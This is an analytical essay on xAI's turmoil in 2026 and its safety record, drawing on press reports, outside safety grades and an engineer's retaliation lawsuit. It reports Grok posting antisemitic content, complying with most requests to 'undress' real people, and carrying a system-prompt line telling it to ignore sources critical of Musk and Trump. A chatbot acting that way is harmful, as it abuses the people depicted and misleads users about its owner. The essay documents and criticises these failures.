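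In November xAI laid off most of the Grok Imagine team, about 60 people, according to The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*. TMTPost's Chinese news brief, *报道称SpaceX裁撤Grok Imagine视频团队约60名员工，仅留少数人员维持产品*, reported that the company kept a few people to run the product and moved resources to coding tools and an AI agent called Grok Bot. The structure created in the February reorganisation, which Musk said the company's new size required, did not last the year. Imagine had been one of its four areas, and another, Macrohard, had stalled within about a month.

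xAI's efforts to catch up were expensive. It first hired two employees from Cursor, a company that makes AI coding software, and in August SpaceX bought the whole company for $60 billion, about twice what investors had thought it was worth nine months earlier. At a meeting with Cursor's staff at about that time, Musk reportedly said that xAI had "fallen behind" and that he wasn't used to losing. Pearl (2026), in *Not ‘Used to Losing’*, took this from a report in The Information that relied on five anonymous insiders. A speech meant to motivate new staff may exaggerate the problem, but the $60 billion is hard to dismiss as rhetoric.

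*Chaos at xAI* (Elmarhar, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report from July that teams raced to make Grok match each major update to Anthropic's Claude and had named internal chat channels after it. By then Musk was relying on executives from Starlink, SpaceX's satellite-internet business, to steady the company.

In November Musk reportedly renamed an engineers' group chat "Sell Compute Because We Can't Compete". International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat* (2026) connected the name to the company's renting of data center capacity to rivals, including Anthropic and Google. The name was presumably a joke, but the rentals support The Next Web's view that xAI's trouble was not a shortage of equipment. It is much less clear whether the founders could have closed the gap with rivals if they had stayed, because Musk was already unhappy with Grok's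 progress when seven of them still worked there.

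## What the evidence shows about safety at xAI

Former employees have accused xAI of neglecting safety, and outside reviewers rank its safety work near the bottom of the industry. The evidence for this is fairly strong, but very little of it comes from the founders or concerns their reasons for leaving. One former engineer alleges that Jimmy Ba, the cofounder who led safety work, was the main obstacle to it.

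### What two former employees told The Verge

In February 2026, days after Wu and Ba announced their exits, The Verge published interviews with two anonymous former xAI employees, neither of whom it identified as a cofounder. According to Tangermann's *Former xAI Staffers Say They Were Burned Out by the Company’s Carelessness*, one called safety a "dead org" at xAI. The other said there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company" and that Musk wanted a "more unhinged" model because he saw safety as a kind of censorship.

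The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted more of the article in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*. The employee who spoke of a "dead org" said that xAI had let its safety team go, and that this partly explained Grok's turn towards sexual content. He said almost no safety review remained beyond basic filters for material such as child sexual abuse images. His former colleague said that engineers sent changes straight to the live product and that for a long time nobody reviewed them. Given the basic filters, "zero safety" was at least a slight exaggeration.

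Neither employee is quoted as saying that a particular founder left over safety. One said that many people at the company were disillusioned by the sexual content and the disregard for safety, but these people may or may not have included founders. The Decoder's headline, *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*, went further than the interviews the article summarised. Both employees also complained that xAI was only catching up with its rivals.

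### Musk's reply

Mowshowitz posted some of these quotations on X. Musk replied that "everyone's job is safety" and that safety was not a "fake department with no power to assuage the concerns of outsiders". He added that Tesla and SpaceX had no safety teams, yet made the safest car and the safest rocket.

Musk did not dispute the claim that the safety team had gone, and he came close to confirming it by explaining why xAI could do without one.

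Mowshowitz answered that Tesla has an Environmental, Health and Safety team and that SpaceX has teams for flight safety and mission assurance. The SpaceX example is stronger, because a team like Tesla's usually deals with hazards to workers rather than car design. He also pointed out that four chatbots, including Grok, all named a carmaker other than Tesla as the safest, which is rather weak evidence.

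Musk's comparison would not help xAI much even if he were right about both companies. Regulators can order a carmaker to recall a dangerous car, and NASA examines a spacecraft before its astronauts fly in it. In early 2026 few outside bodies had comparable power to check a chatbot before its release, so xAI depended more on its own staff to find problems.

Musk has a point that a safety team is useless if nobody has to listen to it. But shared responsibility seems to have failed with Grok because nobody in particular had to act on warnings. *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, also from February 2026, reported that safety staff at X struggled to work out which xAI team to contact with their concerns.

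### The safety team and Grok's safeguards

The Post interviewed more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI, as well as people familiar with Musk's thinking. Some were anonymous, and these may include the two people who spoke to The Verge. However, the Post's account also rests on internal documents it obtained.

Two sources said that xAI's AI safety team had only two or three members for most of 2025. The team was supposed to prevent major harms, such as users building cyberweapons. Similar teams at OpenAI and other rivals had dozens of people. A small group of senior leaders at xAI shared the other main responsibilities for product safety, AI safety and model behaviour, and three of them announced in early December that they were leaving.

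The Post does not give their reasons. Its account also differs slightly from The Verge's, because people who announce their own departures may have resigned, while a team that is let go has been dismissed. In both accounts, xAI had lost most of its experienced safety staff by the start of 2026. It then advertised new safety roles and tried to hire more people for the safety team, so "dead org" describes that winter better than the months that followed. The hiring is also hard to reconcile with Musk's argument that a dedicated team was unnecessary.

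Grok's public failures are evidence about xAI's safeguards that does not depend on former staff. In July 2025 the chatbot posted attacks on Jews on X and called itself "MechaHitler". According to a letter to xAI published by Senator Hickenlooper's office (2025), this came days after the company announced a significant improvement to Grok, and Grok had repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI then said it had "taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". An effective filter of that kind would have caught most of the posts, so xAI either had no such filter before or had one that worked badly.

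xAI released its Grok 4 model the same month without a safety report, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. Developers use these reports to disclose how they tested a model for dangerous abilities and what they found. A company can test a model without publishing the results, but outsiders then have to take its word for it.

The sexualised images of the following winter are better evidence about safety at xAI, because the company had deliberately loosened its rules. Siddiqui and colleagues reported that xAI originally told staff who label training material to skip sexual content, so that Grok would not learn to make it. That rule had changed by the summer of 2025. One person who worked with the image generator said that users had often asked Grok to "undress" someone since the spring, and estimated that it complied about 90 per cent of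 the time.

Safety staff at X repeatedly warned managers that the company's AI tools could let users make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. X detected child abuse material mostly by comparing uploads with a database of known illegal images, which would not include newly generated ones. In December xAI nevertheless built its image-editing tools into X, making them available to anyone with an account. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok produced 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December, including about 23,000 that appeared to depict children.

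Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors generated by Grok, and that Grok refuses to produce anything illegal. In January X announced that it would block revealing images of real people in places where such images are illegal, but the Post found that US users of the Grok app could still make them. A larger safety team might have caught the gap in the filters, but it could hardly have prevented the scandal if managers were ignoring the warnings they already had.

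### The safety framework and outside grades

xAI has published a safety framework, a document in which an AI company lists the dangerous abilities it will test for, the results that would worry it and what it would do about them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, assessed the framework along with the rest of xAI's safety work. Reviewers found some useful analysis of threats and some thresholds for identifying risks. But nothing in the framework ties a breached threshold to a decision about releasing the model, and it names no person or body with authority to decide. The reviewers called the thresholds "effectively non-binding".

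Even so, the framework was one of xAI's better results. It earned a D and ranked fifth of nine companies in that category, ahead of four that had published no framework. Overall, xAI received an F and ranked seventh. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) had given xAI a D and ranked it fourth of eight.

| Area | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | D | D- |
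| Current harms | F | F |
| Safety frameworks | D+ | D |
| Existential safety | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | D | F |
| Information sharing | C | D |
| Overall score (maximum 4.3) | 1.17 | 0.65 |

The grades fell most in governance and information sharing, so the fall does not show that Grok itself became much more dangerous in those seven months. For the first time since the index began, xAI also failed to return the institute's survey. The institute acknowledges that it relies mainly on public information and has difficulty telling poor transparency from poor practice. Its finding of "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" therefore does not rule out a team that xAI has not disclosed.

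The institute campaigns on AI risk and is not neutral, but seven outside experts set the grades. They graded every company harshly, giving even top-ranked Anthropic only a C+, so xAI's rank is more informative than its F. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) tested Grok itself and reached a similar verdict. In January it rated Grok's overall risk "Unacceptable", citing safety failures, poor age verification and failing content moderation.

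Ba, who had led safety at xAI, said in his farewell that he expected self-improving AI within a year. The most relevant ability to test for that danger is skill at AI research, and the institute's reviewers found that xAI had published no data on it.

### Devin Kim's lawsuit

The most detailed accusation from a named insider comes from Devin Kim, an engineer who joined xAI in 2024 and later led research tooling for Grok. On 9 June 2026 he sued xAI and SpaceX in a California state court in Santa Clara County, alleging retaliation and wrongful discharge. No court has tested his claims. A law firm's post, *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns*, gives the case number as 26CV495445.

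Kim says he repeatedly warned his supervisors that xAI was not giving safety enough priority. The risks he raised included discrimination, misinformation and help with developing dangerous weapons, according to the Daily Journal's *Former xAI engineer alleges retaliation over AI safety warnings* (2026). His complaint, quoted in Reuters' *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns* (2026), alleged that this neglect "virtually guaranteed that the Company would commit unlawful acts". The complaint probably emphasizes unlawful acts because California's main whistleblower law protects employees who report suspected lawbreaking, and a general worry about AI might not qualify.

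In the suit, Kim blames Ba, who was Kim's supervisor, and not Musk. Kim alleges that Musk expected xAI to put proper safety testing in place, but that Ba disregarded Musk's instructions and rejected the safeguards Kim proposed. eWeek's *xAI Fired Engineer Who Raised Grok Safety Concerns, Lawsuit Claims* (2026) described further allegations that Ba tried to avoid safety testing the European Union required for a coding model, Grok Code 1, and that he would rather release a riskier model than one that performed worse.

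Kim planned to present his safety findings to the company's leaders in the week of 15 September 2025. He says Ba met with him shortly beforehand and abruptly fired him without a clear explanation. He wants compensatory and punitive damages and a declaration that the two companies broke the law.

xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond when Reuters asked for comment. By early December 2026 there appeared to be no public reply from either company or from Ba, and no ruling. Ba is not a defendant, so he has no obligation to file an answer of his own.

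Kim's concern about safety seems sincere. He made his allegations under his own name, and the nonprofit Center for AI Safety had appointed him its president the week before he sued. But he is also seeking money, and his employer could have fired him for reasons that his complaint leaves out. Blaming Ba also helps his case, because he can argue that he was carrying out the owner's wishes when his supervisor dismissed him.

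Kim's account of Musk conflicts with The Verge's. Kim says Musk wanted safety testing and a subordinate resisted it, while one of The Verge's sources says Musk regarded safety as censorship. Both could be partly right. Musk may have wanted tests for weapons risks and legal compliance while disliking limits on what Grok could say or draw. Kim left in September 2025, before The Verge's sources did, so Musk may also have changed his mind.

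If Kim's allegations are true, they also count against Musk's claim that safety was everyone's job at xAI. Kim ran research tooling, treated safety as part of his work and lost his position just before he could present his findings.

### The founders' part in the safety record

Nolan describes Ba as having led xAI's research and safety efforts, but according to Kim's account in the lawsuit, Ba held safety work back. If Kim is right, xAI did not lose its chief safety advocate when Ba resigned, and he is very unlikely to have left in protest at the neglect of safety.

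Even if Kim is wrong, Ba led safety in a year when the team reportedly had two or three members and Grok publicly praised Hitler. He may have asked for more staff and failed to get them. He may also have had little authority as head of safety, given Musk's remark about fake departments with no power. However, there is no public evidence that Ba pressed for stronger safeguards, and he resigned four months before Kim sued.

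Babuschkin also defended the company while he worked there. In February 2025 users found that Grok's system prompt, the instructions it receives before each conversation, included an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that Babuschkin, then chief engineer, blamed a former OpenAI employee. In posts on X he said that this person had made the change without asking anyone, Musk was not involved, and xAI had reversed it as soon as users complained. He thought the system was working as it should.

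This was a reasonable defence of xAI's openness, because users could find the instruction only if xAI let them see the prompt. It was a weaker defence of the company's safeguards, since by Babuschkin's own account a single employee could change what Grok told the public without anyone else checking. A year later, one of The Verge's sources complained of much the same practice.

The other founders share some responsibility, though it is hard to say how much. Nine of the eleven were still at xAI when Grok produced the antisemitic posts, and eight were there when the wave of sexualised images began. Zhang oversaw image generation, but the press accounts do not show what part, if any, he played in loosening the rules or in the December release. Some founders may have objected privately, but they were senior people at a company they had helped build, so their departures alone cannot be counted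 as protests against its safety record.

### Weak safety work and the founders' reasons for leaving

There is good evidence that xAI's safety work was weak, especially its safeguards on what Grok says and draws. Those safeguards failed in public, and the Post's reporting suggests that managers were warned about the images in advance. The evidence is thinner for xAI's work on catastrophic risks such as weapons. It consists mainly of a headcount from two anonymous sources, reviewers' judgements of public documents and Kim's untested allegations.

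The claim that founders left because of this weakness has much less support. No founder has publicly said so. The best evidence for it is Babuschkin's stated interest in safety, but he did not blame xAI. The timing does not support the claim either. Babuschkin was the only one of the nine to leave in the six months after the July 2025 posts, which gave any founder who cared about safeguards an obvious reason to go.

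Safety may still have influenced some of the founders less directly. A researcher can be embarrassed to work on a product known for undressing women without worrying much about dangerous AI, and The Verge's source mentioned disillusionment with both the sexual content and the disregard for safety. Kim's lawsuit could produce better evidence, at least about Ba, because the lawyers may be able to question him under oath if it goes ahead.
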